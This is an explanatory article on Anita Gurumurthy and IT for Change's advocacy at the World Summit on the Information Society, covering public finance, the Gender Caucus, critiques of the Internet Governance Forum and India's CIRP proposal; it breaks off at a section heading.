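# Anita Gurumurthy and IT for Change at the World Summit on the Information Society, from Tunis to the WSIS+20 review

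## What is the World Summit on the Information Society, and who is Anita Gurumurthy?

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations summit on what governments should do about computers, telecommunications and the Internet. It met twice, in Geneva from 10 to 12 December 2003 and in Tunis from 16 to 18 November 2005. UN member states have periodically reviewed progress on its decisions since then, most recently in December 2025. Anita Gurumurthy is the executive director of IT for Change, a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru, India. In debates over the summit and its reviews, IT for Change argued about gender and public finance in 2005, later about the Internet Governance Forum, and in 2025 about artificial intelligence.

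### Geneva and Tunis

The plan for a summit came from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, whose members took it up in 1998. The ITU Council decided in 2001 to hold the summit in two phases, according to the ITU's page *Resolution 73 (Minneapolis, 1998) of the International Telecommunication Union*. The UN General Assembly welcomed this arrangement in resolution 56/183 that December. The Global Centre for ICT in Parliament's *World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS)* records that the Assembly wanted a common vision of the information society, with a declaration and a plan of action.

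In Geneva, governments committed themselves to a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented Information Society" in the Declaration of Principles. In the Plan of Action, they turned the principles into "action lines", each a topic with objectives. Under paragraph 29 of the Plan, WSIS delegates at the second phase in Tunis were to follow up the Geneva decisions and draw up final documents aimed at narrowing the digital divide, the gap between those who have access to the technology and those who do not.

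The Tunis summit also took up two disputes that, according to the ITU, governments had failed to settle in Geneva: who should pay for information and communication technologies (ICTs) in poor countries, and how to govern the Internet. WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) covers both, as well as follow-up, and opens with the recognition that "it is now time to move from principles to action". A shorter text, the Tunis Commitment, reaffirmed what governments had agreed in Geneva.

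### How civil society took part

Governments negotiated these texts at preparatory committee meetings, or PrepComs. A non-governmental organisation (NGO) that wanted to attend had to apply six weeks ahead. The WSIS Executive Secretariat checked whether the applicant's work was relevant, with help from a UN liaison office, and the governments on the committee decided whether to admit it. Organisations that had consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council could register without applying.

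Once inside, the NGOs began to organise themselves in a series of plenary meetings at the first PrepCom in July 2002, according to *Civil society plenary group* by Isis International, a feminist communications organisation in Manila. Smaller caucuses formed around particular subjects. About twenty caucuses and working groups existed by February 2003, when the Internet Governance Caucus started with three or four people, as its co-founder Park (2004) recalled in a mailing-list message. The older WSIS Gender Caucus formed at the African regional meeting and was meeting daily by the first PrepCom, according to the International Women's Tribune Centre's *Statement re Participation of Women in the WSIS Preparatory Process* (2002). In its *Input to WSIS* (2002), the caucus listed parliaments, governments, companies and UN bodies, as well as civil society, among those it represented. Gurumurthy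 and IT for Change later did much of their work through it.

In February 2003 the PrepCom created a Civil Society Bureau to carry the views of all these groups into the formal talks. Capdevila (2003), in *Civil Society Wins a Place at WSIS Table*, was too hopeful in reporting for the news agency IPS that NGOs would now take part "on equal footing with governments and business". On 8 December 2003, two days before the summit opened, the WSIS Civil Society Plenary unanimously adopted its own declaration, *Shaping Information Societies for Human Needs* (2003). In it, the plenary complained that the official documents did not adequately reflect what its members had said over two years of meetings.

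IT for Change had a harsher explanation of why the UN had invited civil society. In a working paper for a South Asian seminar, *Civil Society and Feminist Engagement at WSIS* (2005), the organisation traced the summit to a time when rich countries expected private companies to lead the new information economy. A consulting firm, a US foundation and the UN Development Programme had written the report that set the terms for using technology in development, and ministries in the South, hoping to export software, accepted those terms. In this account, the UN opened the summit to NGOs partly to make the heavy presence of companies look respectable. This is a guess about motive, and the evidence offered is circumstantial, chiefly that people from IT multinationals and other private firms dominated the UN task force on the subject. IT for Change did credit civil society with moving the Geneva Declaration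 away from a narrow concern with technology and markets, but found that the old language had returned in the Plan of Action. It added that most of the organisations in that first effort came from the North.

The summit's name for this mixed way of working has outlived it. Multistakeholder governance means policy-making in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. "Take part" can cover a great deal, from a three-minute speech to a vote. In the Geneva Declaration governments gave the other groups a role in developing the information society "and, as appropriate, in decision-making processes", without explaining when it would be appropriate. Even so, the idea was "really quite revolutionary at the time", in the judgement of a senior adviser at the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society organisations,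 writing in GISWatch's *Cornerstone, Achilles heel or "fake news"?*

The same adviser says the term later split people who had been allies during the summit. Many governments in the global South call Internet governance democratic when states decide as equals and everyone else offers advice. North American and West European governments mostly avoid the word "democratic" here and prefer "multistakeholder". Southern NGOs often need Northern governments' support against censorship and Internet shutdowns at home, but side with their own governments on economic interests and development aid. This conflict helps explain much of IT for Change's later argument.

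### The Tunis compromise

Disagreement over Internet governance nearly caused the summit to fail. In *Unlocking enhanced cooperation*, a January 2014 interview, Githaiga, Kovacs, Varon Ferraz and their interviewer, Lea Kaspar, describe the positions. Many developing countries wanted a central intergovernmental body to make global Internet policy. Civil society groups in particular wanted a process open to everyone. The United States, Australia, Japan and, to some extent, the European Union urged caution about any change. At the last minute, the negotiators agreed to start two separate processes.

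The first was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting where anyone may discuss Internet policy. In paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a "new forum for multi-stakeholder policy dialogue" by the second quarter of 2006; IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF* reproduces the text. The forum cannot make decisions, and the Agenda expressly makes it non-binding.

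The second process, called enhanced cooperation, was mainly for the benefit of governments. According to paragraph 69, quoted in ITU (2013), its purpose was "to enable governments, on an equal footing," to carry out their responsibilities in international Internet policy, but not in day-to-day technical management. "Equal footing" here means equal with one another. Nitin Desai, who chaired the UN working group on Internet governance between the two phases, later observed that technical experts and private bodies ran the Internet and that governments "other than one" (the United States) stood outside.

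The negotiators created a forum for those who wanted an open discussion and promised "enhanced cooperation" to those who wanted a say for all governments. They chose a convener and a date for the forum, which has met since 2006. For enhanced cooperation, they asked the Secretary-General to begin a process but never specified how it should work. The UN did not set up a working group to examine the mandate until 2013, under its Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which follows up WSIS each year. Halfway through the group's term, Githaiga and colleagues found that its members still could not agree on who should take part and in what capacity.

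The text allows more than one answer, presumably because the negotiators could not have agreed on a more precise one. Saudi Arabia and India read paragraph 69 literally, as describing a process among governments, with other groups at most consulted. Sweden, Finland, the United Kingdom and Japan thought that enhanced cooperation was already under way in open bodies such as the IGF. Brazil took a middle position, wanting a multilateral arrangement that fully involved the other groups. Varon Ferraz argued for the inclusive reading, since other paragraphs of the Agenda speak of "all stakeholders", and she wished everyone would drop so vague a term. Her reading fits the Agenda as a whole better than it fits paragraph 69, which names only governments.

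### The later reviews, and what a review can do

The first full review, known as WSIS+10, ran from 2013 to 16 December 2015, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/125 and asked for another high-level meeting in 2025 (UN DESA, *Zero Draft*, 2025). The IGF received five more years after a review in 2010 and ten more in 2015, so its mandate would run out at the end of 2025 (APC, 2025). The 20-year review, WSIS+20, therefore also had to settle the forum's future. The Assembly concluded the review by consensus on 17 December 2025 with resolution 80/173.

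A resolution of this sort records what governments say they will do. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can make recommendations to states but has no general power to legislate for them. A government that joins a consensus does not take on legal duties as it would by ratifying a treaty, so no court will hear a complaint that a country ignored the Geneva Plan of Action. The Assembly does have authority over the UN's own work, and can extend the IGF, order reports and set the date of the next review. In 2025, according to IISD, it asked the Secretary-General for a progress report every two years and called another high-level meeting for 2035. Beyond the UN, the effect depends on what states do at home. APC says in its guide that governments need national and regional laws and policies to put WSIS outcomes into practice.

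People spend months on the wording of a clause partly because agreed language lasts. Diplomats quote it in the next resolution, and campaigners quote it to their own governments. Consensus also gives every state some leverage over phrases it dislikes, so getting a strong demand into the final text is an achievement, even if nobody can enforce it.

### Gurumurthy, IT for Change and its coalitions

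Gurumurthy helped found IT for Change and, according to its *ITfC Leadership Team*, now leads its research and advocacy on data and AI governance, the regulation of online platforms, and feminist approaches to digital justice. She criticises UN digital policy but also serves on UN expert bodies, including the CSTD's working group on data governance. She was also on the High Level Committee of NetMundial+10, a conference on Internet governance. The colleagues who appear with her most often in the WSIS record are Parminder Jeet Singh, whom an undated ICANN page lists as the organisation's executive director; Nandini Chami, its deputy director; and Sadhana Sanjay, who researches labour, data and digital trade.

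IT for Change was founded in 2000 as a not-for-profit society under the law of the Indian state of Karnataka. It has consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council and describes its fields as education, gender, governance, community informatics and Internet policy. More recently it has added the governance of platforms, data and AI. According to Loughborough University, a research partner, it also has a field office in Mysuru called Prakriye, where staff try out other ways of using media and technology with local communities.

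IT for Change usually works with other organisations in UN negotiations. During the Tunis phase it wrote joint texts with APC, the Gender Caucus and several groups concerned with development finance. For WSIS+20 it worked mainly through the Global Digital Justice Forum (GDJF), a coalition of civil society organisations, mostly from the global South, with allies in the North. APC and IT for Change convened a GDJF strategy meeting in Johannesburg in February 2025. In May the coalition published a call to action, *Digital Justice, Now!*, which more than 70 organisations endorsed within weeks. Its four agendas covered human rights, the Internet as a global commons, a just economic order based on "digital non-alignment", and a sustainable digital transition. In APC's account of the campaign, Gurumurthy says that today's technological paradigm has "only produced economies of exploitation and societies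 of exclusion".

### When her involvement began

IT for Change's list of its contributions to the Tunis phase begins with a conference in November 2004, and Singh dates the organisation's work in this field from the same year. But Gurumurthy had already spoken at the summit on 10 December 2003, the opening day in Geneva. She represented IT for Change and DAWN, a network of feminists from the global South, on a panel about globalised media, fundamentalism and militarism. *Women make a stand to counter globalised media and ICT systems*, a report by the panel's organiser, Isis International, summarises her talk. The Isis archive lists an article by Gurumurthy (2004), *Knowledge Economy*, as a paper from the same panel.

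She told the audience that the global IT economy had not benefited women, who held its lower-level jobs, and that patents were turning publicly owned knowledge, such as farming technology, into the property of a few monopolies. Isis quotes her as concluding, "We constantly advocate global commons, but what we actually need is local commons." The written text on the website of her organisation, IT for Change, is *Globalised media and ICT systems* (2003), which has no named author but follows the same argument. It is milder about the global commons, and proposes preserving them as a defence against commercial takeover and having women lead in building local ones.

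IT for Change's page about the Geneva phase lists papers at two panels that day but mentions no drafting or lobbying, so there is no basis for saying that Gurumurthy had a part in the Geneva texts. The accreditation lists support this conclusion. IT for Change is missing from the WSIS Executive Secretariat's list of June 2004 and appears in the January 2005 list, among the organisations recommended for the second PrepCom of the Tunis phase. By then Gurumurthy had already given the first paper on her organisation's list of papers, on gender, ICTs and development, at the regional conference in Damascus on 22 and 23 November 2004.

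## What did Gurumurthy and IT for Change argue for in the Tunis phase?

Between late 2004 and the Tunis summit, Gurumurthy and her colleagues repeatedly made two demands in their writing. They wanted governments to accept that private investment would not be enough for ICTD, the use of ICTs for development, and that public money had to play a central part. They also wanted the summit to set up a permanent UN body for ICT policy. They got some favourable sentences on funding but no money, and very little on the UN body.

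### The argument of the 2005 chapter

Gurumurthy's fullest account is "Tracking the development agenda at WSIS", a chapter of *Visions in Process II* (2005). The book, edited by Olga Drossou and Heike Jensen, went to press a few weeks before the summit. Much of the chapter explains how a set of ideas about technology and poverty became orthodox before many people in the poorer countries had examined them.

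She traces these ideas to the Digital Opportunity Initiative report of 2001, which IT for Change had already criticised in its seminar paper. Donors based their policies on the report, as did national governments that lacked the expertise to respond. In a paper for *Gender in the Information Society* (2006), which they edited with colleagues, she and Parminder Jeet Singh attribute the report to the consulting firm Accenture, the Markle Foundation and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). They object above all to its claim that projects with a "business model" were the most likely to succeed. Governments in the South had traditionally treated basic development infrastructure as a public responsibility, but this field of development started from the market.

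Her main example is the telecentre, a place where villagers share computers and an Internet connection. International agencies promoted a standard design, paid little attention to development work already under way nearby, and expected each centre to support itself from what she calls "(often imagined) revenue models". So communities had to become a market for digital services before they knew what the services could do for them. Companies such as Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard joined as partners, with hardly any local debate about who would hold power in the partnership. Most of the people who evaluated the projects had ties to the donors or the technology suppliers, so nobody corrected the approach.

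Gurumurthy blamed governments and civil society in both the North and the South. Northern governments had seen technology change their own institutions, yet had little to offer the South beyond mobile phones and a place in the outsourcing business. Northern civil society was sympathetic but put most of its effort into media and communication rights. Southern governments asked for infrastructure funds at WSIS but at home left ICTD to telecom and IT ministries that understood markets better than development. They could not agree even on free software, which Brazil favoured while India worked extensively with Microsoft. Some Southern civil society groups had adopted the market-led model uncritically, and others dismissed ICTD as a distraction from real problems. She saw nothing in this field like the expertise that had helped campaigners shut down World Trade Organization meetings in Seattle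 and Cancún.

Gurumurthy hoped that the right public investment would change institutions, helping officials coordinate better and work more openly, and letting villages devise their own solutions. She calls the value of the technology for development "reasonably well demonstrated", but she cites no results for this, and earlier in the chapter she describes the outcomes of early experiments as mixed. Her case on financing depends on this claim. When developing countries asked for committed funds in February 2005, their opponents answered that health and poverty relief were more important. Gurumurthy thought this a false choice, since the technology would serve clinics and schools. That is a good reply if the benefits are as large as she believed, but if they are uncertain, a health minister with a fixed budget has reason to wait.

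Gurumurthy wanted a permanent body because she expected the technology to raise more policy questions after Internet governance, beginning with intellectual property. Existing agencies were struggling to fit such questions into their mandates. UNDP, for instance, had been very active around 2000 but had since stopped treating the technology as a focus area and had little presence at WSIS. Developing countries might not soon get another chance to build global rules, so she called for an "overarching global policy body" that would work with the rest of the UN. She did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have. This is a serious omission, because the same ill-prepared Southern delegations would have faced the same Northern ones there. She partly concedes the point when she says that securing such a body would be half the task, and that the rest would depend on how well Southern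 states prepared.

### How "public finance" entered the text

A dispute over funding had nearly wrecked the Geneva summit. Developing countries wanted a Digital Solidarity Fund, while rich countries thought existing sources were adequate if developing countries used them better. Governments referred the dispute to a Task Force on Financial Mechanisms, which UNDP coordinated, and took up its report at the second PrepCom of the Tunis phase, in Geneva from 17 to 25 February 2005.

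On the first day, Gurumurthy addressed the government plenary. APC's *Statement read by Anita Gurumurthy on financing the information* (2005) lists the groups she spoke for: APC, IT for Change, the Gender Caucus, the Swiss organisation Bread for All, the communication-rights campaign CRIS and the Instituto del Tercer Mundo. They accepted that private investment was a great opportunity but argued that it "cannot displace the central role of public finance".

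They argued that information networks are a global public good because each new user makes the network more valuable to everyone already on it. A company that runs a cable to a remote village can charge the villagers but not the people elsewhere who can now reach them, so it will build too few such cables, and public money can make up the difference. Strictly speaking, this is a network externality rather than a public good, since a company can easily shut out people who do not pay, but the case for a subsidy is much the same. Gurumurthy and Singh were uneasy about arguing this way. In their 2006 paper, they observed that civil society had relied on the growing value of networks because an appeal to communication rights alone seemed inadequate, and that advocates now had to present whatever was good for the poor as good for business.

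Willie Currie of APC, an alternate member of the Task Force, wrote about the lobbying in APCNews. A separate civil society group, the WSIS Finance Caucus, had worked on the joint statement but refused at the last minute to support it. The remaining organisations formed an informal coalition and submitted their own wording for the chapter on finance. They followed government sessions that often ran until ten at night, and lobbied delegations to keep their amendments. Currie concluded that written proposals could have more effect than any speech, since governments often ignored speeches.

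The text on financing did change before governments adopted it. In the WSIS PrepCom's *Alternative Draft Text for Chapter Two of the Operational Part* (2005), dated a week before the meeting, its president tied past financing to "the business cycles of the ICT industry". In the adopted text, reproduced in the WSIS Executive Secretariat's *Report of the Tunis phase of the World Summit* (2006), governments acknowledge that public investment paid for most of the infrastructure in developing countries in the past. They add, in paragraph 21 of the Tunis Agenda, that "public finance plays a crucial role" in serving rural areas and disadvantaged populations. IT for Change claims a share of the credit for this point and for a mention of initiatives by local governments and communities.

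In her chapter of Drossou and Jensen's book, Chantal Peyer of Bread for All counts the proposed changes from the first written consultation. Of the 99 amendments, 81 came from developing countries, nine from wealthy ones, two from business and seven from a coalition of civil society groups. She concludes that governments would never have recognised the need for public financing without the developing countries' insistence. Her judgement of who deserves credit carries some weight because she had no obvious motive to play down the coalition's role. Bread for All belonged to it, and she circulated its statement herself in *Statement on financing* (Peyer, 2005).

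A count of proposals measures effort better than influence. The WSIS PrepCom-2 Sub-Committee's *Compilation of Comments on Chapter Two of the Operational Part* (2005) includes one of the few proposals from a wealthy country, a paragraph by Canada about the Task Force's report. Governments adopted that paragraph word for word as paragraph 5 of the Tunis Agenda. Currie says the coalition got the point about public finance into the text and defended it there, with support from delegations of rich and poor countries. The two accounts are compatible. Most likely the coalition supplied or sharpened some of the language, and developing countries, which were already unhappy with the draft and could withhold their consent, kept it in the text.

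The coalition's more specific requests fared worse:

| What the coalition asked for in February 2005 | What governments adopted in November 2005 |
|---|---|
| A commitment in the political text to "the central role of public resources" | Recognition of "the central role of public policy" in setting the framework for raising resources |
| A reference to backbone networks in Africa | A reference to regional backbone networks, without naming Africa |
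| A global policy and financing facility, which would explore a global tax and contributions from owners of commercial domain names | A suggestion that development organisations consider an online forum for sharing information about projects and funding |
| A Digital Solidarity Fund with its seat in Africa and a commitment to free software | A welcome for the fund as a voluntary mechanism, with neither condition |

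The change from "public resources" to "public policy" matters because a government can have a policy without spending anything. According to ALAI's *Report from Geneva WSIS 2 Prepcom* (2005), Ghana and the European Union had worked out a compromise by the last day of the PrepCom, under which states would "welcome" a fund that local governments had set up on the initiative of Geneva and Lyon. Currie saw this as a trade in which developing countries stopped pressing for a large new global fund and donors conceded that public finance had a role. He also thought that developing countries' governments were much happier demanding a fund than examining the barriers they had put in the way of community radio and private operators. IT for Change and its allies returned to the idea of a financing task force in 2025.

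### The work in the Gender Caucus

IT for Change made many of the same points through the WSIS Gender Caucus. In January 2005 the caucus, together with DAWN, IT for Change and AMARC Africa, an association of community radio stations, submitted amendments to the draft Tunis Commitment, the summit's political text (WSIS Gender Caucus, 2005). The draft contained no commitment to gender equality or women's empowerment, and the four groups said they could not regard it as final until this changed. They inserted "gender equitable" where governments repeated their Geneva promise of a "people-centred" information society. The adopted text included neither this phrase nor "including the gender digital divide", which the groups had added in two places.

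They were slightly more successful with a warning that, without suitable policies, the technology could widen existing gaps, including the one between men and women. Governments had left the warning in brackets, which mark disputed wording, and the caucus asked them to remove the brackets. In the adopted version, governments kept the mention of the gap between men and women but turned the warning into a reassurance that suitable policies "could prevent" such divisions from growing.

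On 18 February, the day after Gurumurthy's speech, Magaly Pazello of DAWN delivered the WSIS Gender Caucus' *Statement of the Gender Caucus* (2005), which set out the caucus's position on financing. IT for Change says that it wrote this position with DAWN and AMARC Africa. The caucus complained of a "disproportionate emphasis on private investment". It argued that markets had not reached the places that the draft itself called "less attractive", and that most of the people left out were women, which national figures for telephones or Internet access could hide. Someone would also have to cover the cost of bringing in the poorest women, who faced the most obstacles and would take the longest to benefit. The caucus was wary of partnerships with companies because women were unlikely to control them.

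From 25 July to 13 August, IT for Change moderated online discussions for the WSIS Gender Caucus on Internet governance, the Millennium Development Goals, financing and the follow-up to WSIS. The questions in *WSIS- Gender Caucus Online discussions* (2005) are surprisingly basic for a group less than four months from the summit. Participants were still asking how Internet governance concerned women's interests at all, and whether public investment might undercut the incentives that had made the technology cheap. The moderators collected contributions to position papers through Gurumurthy's email address.

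IT for Change also lists a submission that it made for the caucus to the UN's Working Group on Internet Governance. By 23 September, in a briefing paper for the third PrepCom, the WSIS Gender Caucus (2005) had asked for a "multilateral" mechanism in which civil society and business would participate fully and equally, and for equal numbers of women and men at every level. The first request doesn't explain how governments can keep a process multilateral while others take part as equals, a question that IT for Change later discussed much more fully.

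The September intervention on follow-up was closest to Gurumurthy's own proposal. The PrepCom president had circulated new versions of paragraphs 10, 11 and 29 of the draft, which weakened an earlier commitment to set up machinery for carrying out the summit's decisions. Several civil society groups objected in a joint paper that IT for Change had contributed to. On 5 September IT for Change submitted a second paper, in which the WSIS Gender Caucus (2005) supported the first. The groups and the caucus asked for teams of governments and others to work on each action line under "a well defined overall coordination body", which would also take up new issues as they arose. Governments chose to revise the mandate of an existing commission, the CSTD.

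The caucus did win one paragraph of the Tunis Commitment. Its September briefing had proposed that governments recognise a "gender digital divide" and reaffirm their commitment to women's empowerment "so that we can overcome this divide", and paragraph 23 follows this proposal closely, in places word for word. In her chapter for Gurumurthy and colleagues, Heike Jensen counted only four other references to women in the two Tunis texts. Governments ignored the proposals to reserve funds for gender equality, including the caucus's request that at least half of every budget go to measures for girls and women. They also declined to guarantee women a significant number of seats in Internet governance bodies.

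### Was the caucus worth joining?

Gurumurthy was critical of her own movement. IT for Change's seminar paper of April 2005 complained that feminist advocates lacked clear positions on financing and Internet governance. When she and Singh published the paper in 2006, after the summit, they repeated the complaint and added follow-up as a third area. They wrote that many gender advocates had not considered the February debate on public finance especially relevant to women. They also mocked the habit of replacing "people" with "men and women" as "semantic jugglery", though IT for Change had signed the January amendments, which made the same substitution.

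The caucus's papers show a fairly definite position on financing by February 2005, so the complaint looks overstated. But IT for Change and two allies had drafted that position, and its existence doesn't show that many people understood it or would fight for it. Franklin (2005), in *Gender Advocacy at the World Summit on the Information Society*, found much the same from interviews with participants. A few dedicated people did much of the work, and non-experts struggled with the technical nature of financing and Internet governance.

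Susanna George went further and questioned whether women's groups from the South should be in such a caucus. She was executive director of Isis International when she gave the April 2004 talk published as Isis' *Mainstreaming Gender as Strategy*. Isis had worked with the caucus for a while during the Geneva phase, then decided that it could not make Southern organisations' more critical arguments alongside consultants from the North and gender advocates from multinational companies. The caucus was limited to positions that an NGO worker from the South and the head of Hewlett-Packard could both accept. In George's view, that meant one or two paragraphs on gender equality in a text that otherwise favoured the market.

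The Tunis phase supports her account of the result, but less clearly her account of the cause. Women again got one good paragraph and a few mentions. Yet the caucus had openly criticised the reliance on private investment, a position a technology company would have been unlikely to choose. By then it had also merged with a working group made up only of NGOs, which may have changed what its members were willing to say. It was governments that turned down the caucus's stronger proposals.

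Gurumurthy and Singh shared much of George's analysis and quoted her at length, but they thought that Southern feminists had little choice but to take part. Their reasons were partly practical, since telecentres and online public services were still taking shape and women could claim a place in them more easily at the start than later. They also described working "inside" and "outside" at once, with activists supporting their government at the UN and opposing it at home. Their example was outsourcing, which worsens the unequal relation between capital and labour but also creates jobs for women in the South. An Indian feminist might therefore back her delegation against Northern governments that wanted to restrict outsourcing, which an ally from the North might find hard to understand. The strategy is demanding for small organisations, and it gives them influence only where their government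 already wants something similar, as was roughly the case with public finance.

### The verdict of December 2005

A month after the summit, following an online consultation, WSIS civil society groups issued their joint assessment, *Much more could have been achieved* (2005). IT for Change says it was "closely associated" with the drafting, and the organisation's influence is easiest to see in the section on development and financing. The groups wrote that WSIS had fallen short of expectations and that Tunis, billed as the "summit of solutions", had produced nothing concrete on development priorities. They repeated the argument from Gurumurthy's chapter that ICTD should not have to compete directly with other development sectors for funds. They also claimed the paragraphs on public policy and public finance as civil society's work, a partial balance to a text that otherwise leaned towards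 the market.

Gurumurthy and Singh had grown more pessimistic by then as well. In the April draft of their paper, IT for Change had seen the first signs that WSIS was turning towards the South's development needs. In the published version, they said that this turn had not really happened. The joint statement was warmer about the new Internet Governance Forum, which civil society had wanted since 2003, but already insisted that it should be more than a place for dialogue.

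## Why does IT for Change object to the way the Internet Governance Forum works?

IT for Change accepts the idea of an open forum, but objects that governments made two promises in Tunis, kept only the easier part of one, and then used the IGF as a substitute for the other. People discuss Internet policy at the IGF, while companies and a few powerful states still decide it.

### The argument from the Tunis Agenda

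IT for Change's case starts from four paragraphs of the Tunis Agenda. In paragraph 72, governments asked the IGF to hold discussions, connect the bodies that deal with different parts of Internet policy, help with training, assess how far WSIS principles guided the running of the Internet, and make recommendations on emerging issues. In paragraph 69, they promised one another an equal footing on international policy. In paragraph 29, they agreed that the management of the Internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with everyone else fully involved. Paragraph 35 makes authority over public policy "the sovereign right of States", and gives companies an important role in the technical and economic fields and civil society a role "especially at community level".

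IT for Change reads these paragraphs as a single design, in which anyone may speak at the IGF and governments, meeting as equals, then decide. If governments never meet as equals, the discussion doesn't lead to a joint decision, and whoever already has power makes the policy. At a CSTD meeting in May 2012, Parminder Jeet Singh named the United States first among those with this power, meaning both its government and its "monopoly Internet companies" (*Meeting on Enhanced Cooperation on Public Policy Issues Pertaining to the Internet*, 2012). He then named the rich countries that make Internet policy together in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe. Their choices soon spread across the network, including to countries that had no say in them.

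Paragraph 35 is awkward for a civil society organisation to rely on, because it supports the case for keeping companies away from decisions but also gives civil society only a small, mostly local role. Singh conceded in the same speech that nobody need remain "too closely stuck" to the Tunis definition of roles, but he wanted to keep the distinction between public and private interests.

### How the criticism developed

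IT for Change had complained about the IGF since its first meeting, in Athens in 2006. In *Taking stock and the way forward*, Singh (2007) praised the open format. The organisers had accepted every workshop request, which gave civil society groups more say in the agenda than they usually had at global policy meetings. But he thought the forum could fulfil "just a narrow part of its mandate" and saw no plans for the rest. Development was the overall theme in Athens, yet most workshops ignored it. Singh concluded that open participation is not enough when the people most interested in a subject have the least capacity to pursue it. He wanted the IGF to commission expert papers and run its own workshops. He also wanted it to invite the US government, the ITU and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, to hold open sessions. He suggested that some of the money domain owners pay to ICANN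 could cover the cost.

By February 2013 Gurumurthy was questioning the idea behind the forum as well as its performance. At the close of a UNESCO meeting for the ten-year review, Gurumurthy (2013), in *Statement by Anita Gurumurthy, Executive Director, IT for Change*, called multistakeholderism a "means of engagement" and said "it is not a means of legitimization". On this view, a policy gains legitimacy from working with people, including those who cannot attend, and not from the presence of officials, companies and NGOs in the room. She recommended Jo Freeman's essay "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", a feminist critique which argues that groups claiming to have no leaders have them anyway, and that nobody can hold those leaders to account. To show how power had concentrated online, she noted that ten websites took 31 per cent of US page views in 2001 and about 75 per cent in 2010. These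 figures are good evidence about the market, but they don't show that the same companies controlled what happened at the IGF.

A UN panel had blamed poor cooperation on a lack of trust and humility. At the forum in December 2021, Gurumurthy (2021) replied in *Anita Gurumurthy's Statement at IGF session* that in an unequal world the strongest members of a network will dominate it, and that without clear lines of responsibility nobody has to answer for failures. She also complained that participants moved between companies, technical bodies and NGOs and largely agreed with one another. A columnist for APC who had been to all fourteen IGFs similarly observed in 2019 that people with markedly different views tended not to come, and that speakers would remark approvingly that "obviously no-one here will disagree with me". Because the columnist considers the IGF a success overall, this is better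 evidence that the forum draws mostly like-minded people than anything from IT for Change.

Gurumurthy also told the 2021 audience that WSIS had asked the IGF to host public discussion "and not to forge consensus". But in *Where did the mysterious CIRP come from* (October 2012), Singh complained that richer countries and their allies had stopped the IGF from making recommendations. IT for Change seems to have changed its mind about how much the forum should do. Singh wrote that around 2010, opponents of a new intergovernmental process stopped ignoring enhanced cooperation and began to claim that it was already happening at the IGF. This suggests a reason for the change, since a stronger forum would have made that claim easier to believe.

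At the CSTD in March 2023, Gurumurthy described enhanced cooperation as "unfinished" and said that those who control the technology have little incentive to change things (Gurumurthy, 2023, *Input from Anita Gurumurthy, IT for Change*). She asked governments to use the WSIS+20 review to create "a new UN body on digital issues" but, as with her similar proposal in 2005, left its membership and powers open. She wanted to keep the IGF as a place for dialogue. She also called for a new arrangement for overseeing the Internet's technical management, and for binding rules for social media and other platforms.

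Despite these objections, Gurumurthy has continued to take part in multistakeholder meetings. In April 2024 she held a civil society seat on the committee for NETmundial+10, according to IT for Change's *NETmundial+10 High-Level Executive Committee* (2024). Participants there endorsed guidelines for making multistakeholder processes fairer. On 29 May she joined a panel at the annual WSIS Forum on how to bring open Internet principles into the UN's negotiations, according to IT for Change's *Unlocking Multistakeholder Cooperation within the UN System* (2024).

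### Who should decide, and who should be heard

IT for Change supports a place for civil society, though critics sometimes think it opposes one. Singh's 2012 speech to the CSTD shows this most clearly. He asked whether a representative of Google or Microsoft should vote on policy at the same level as a government. He objected that big companies openly represent private interests, mostly those of people who already have more power than others. Civil society, by contrast, "deepens democracy" by adding to the range of views about what the public interest is. Even so, Singh thought civil society groups would not want an equal role with governments in making the actual decision.

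So IT for Change would give neither group a vote, but it wants to hear much more from civil society. In 2021 Gurumurthy cited a study that counted 294 civil society organisations from the United States, as many as from 95 other countries combined. She wanted the IGF to seek out health activists from the South, who know a good deal about rights over data, and biodiversity campaigners. She also said that states may neglect some sections of the public, which is a reason to include people who don't represent states.

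Singh's distinction is less clear than he suggests. He says that civil society "essentially represents public interest", but an NGO can depend on company money or speak for very few people, and Gurumurthy herself complained of a revolving door between the groups. Singh admitted that governments may also represent their people badly, but answered that people should not abandon democracy just because it is still incomplete.

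### India's proposal for a UN committee

India came closer than any other government to IT for Change's plan with a proposal it made to the UN General Assembly on 26 October 2011. Dushyant Singh (2011), an Indian member of parliament who is not the Singh of IT for Change, read out *India's proposal for a United Nations Committee for Internet-Related Policies (CIRP)*. The committee would consist of fifty states, elected with a fair balance between regions, and would meet in Geneva for two weeks a year. It would develop international policies, help to negotiate treaties, arbitrate disputes and report to the General Assembly. Four advisory groups would assist it, one each for civil society, companies, international organisations, and the technical and academic community. It would also draw on the IGF's discussions.

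IT for Change had done a good deal to promote the idea before India proposed it. Parminder Jeet Singh says the organisation asked for a similar body at a UN meeting in December 2010, some time after the IGF had refused it a workshop on enhanced cooperation. In September 2011 it helped to organise a meeting in Rio for officials and NGOs from India, Brazil and South Africa, and its background paper proposed a committee with nearly the same name as the one India later proposed. The officials wrote the meeting's recommendations among themselves on the last day, which Singh says the organisers had not expected. In May 2012 he called India's text "a good basis to start a dialogue" and said it needed many improvements, which he did not list.

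The plan's committee was to "coordinate and oversee" the bodies responsible for the technical running of the Internet, which seems to go further than paragraph 69 allows. In Tunis, governments had excluded day-to-day technical matters from enhanced cooperation, and a committee overseeing those bodies may find it hard to stay out of such matters.

Index on Censorship (2012) reported that India had made the proposal without consulting civil society, and that academics, journalists and industry associations in India were angry. They feared that many of the fifty states would use the committee to control the Internet for political ends. Index on Censorship also quoted Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an Indian parliamentarian, who called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem". By October 2012 the government appeared to have backed away from it.

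### The case against giving governments the last word

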